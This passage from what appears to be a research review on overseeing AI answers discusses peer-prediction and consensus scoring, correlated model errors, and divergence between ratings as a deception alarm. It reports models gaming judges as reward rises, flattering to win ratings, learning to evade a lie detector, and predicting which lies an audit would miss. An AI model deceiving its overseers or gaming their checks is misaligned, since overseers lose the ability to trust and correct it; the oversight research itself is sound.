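Models may make the same mistake, in which case comparing their answers won't reveal it. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan et al., 2026) found that polling many sampled answers gave no consistent gain in accuracy across five benchmarks, even with up to 25 times the compute of a single answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

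Gao and colleagues also object that students who want matching grades don't need to read the essays, because they can all grade by length or grammar. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the students' own reports can guarantee that honest effort earns the highest reward. AI models could settle on similar easy-to-check features, with length an obvious candidate. The paper also shows that a scheme of random checks and constant payments needs fewer trusted grades than a large group of peer-prediction schemes that also use them.

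Defenders reply that peer prediction rewards information or surprise rather than agreement, so a poll's failure does not prove that these scores will fail too. They also argue that agreement can work when the models' errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models choose among 12 candidate answers from one strong model. On one benchmark, their consensus was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the strong model's own most common answer and 30.0% for a single AI checker. The paper attributes the gain to the low overlap in the models' errors.

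The second reply depends on a condition that a developer can verify only with some known answers. Peer methods look useful for catching an AI that says something it doesn't believe, as a flatterer does, but they cannot expose a falsehood that all the models believe.

### Divergence as a warning sign

A developer who records several signals can also treat disagreements between them as a reason to look more closely. They aren't proof of deception, because each pattern of disagreement could have an innocent explanation.

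| Pattern | Possible innocent explanation | What an overseer should check |
|---|---|---|
| High informativeness ratings, no belief change | The evidence was balanced, or the dispute is about values | Whether the claims are true and relevant, and whether a test shows any learning |
| Belief change, no gain in tested knowledge | The test missed the fact that mattered | Tone, flattery and omitted evidence, and whether judges move just as far for the opposite side |
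| Rising approval, flat accuracy on questions with known answers | The known questions have become too easy | A fresh sample of approved answers, for tricks aimed at the judge |
| High rating at first, low rating later | Bad luck | What the AI promised and what it left out |

The last two patterns have appeared in experiments. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. In Liang and colleagues' study, customers' immediate ratings clearly correlated with real benefit for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but there was no detectable correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings.

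In both cases, however, the researchers could see the problem because they knew the right answers or the outcomes. Neither experiment tested whether an overseer without that knowledge could find deceptive answers by comparing ratings, belief change and test results. The large persuasion experiments did not test this either, and they did not test participants' knowledge.

Even a fairly weak warning sign could help an overseer choose which answers to check when they can't check them all. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and a divergence alarm flags 60% of the deceptive answers and 20% of the honest ones. It would flag 220 answers, 30 of them deceptive, while a random sample of 220 would include only about 11 deceptive answers. But the other 190 flagged answers would be honest, so punishing every flagged answer would mostly punish honest ones, including those that informed a judge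 who had good reason not to change their belief.

An AI trained on the results of such checks might also learn to give answers on which the signals agree, just as Cundy and Gleave's model learned to evade the lie detector. If the overseer checked only divergent answers, the AI could predict which lies would go unchecked, and the 43% and 7% thresholds would no longer apply. An overseer who uses the alarm would still need to check some unflagged answers at random.
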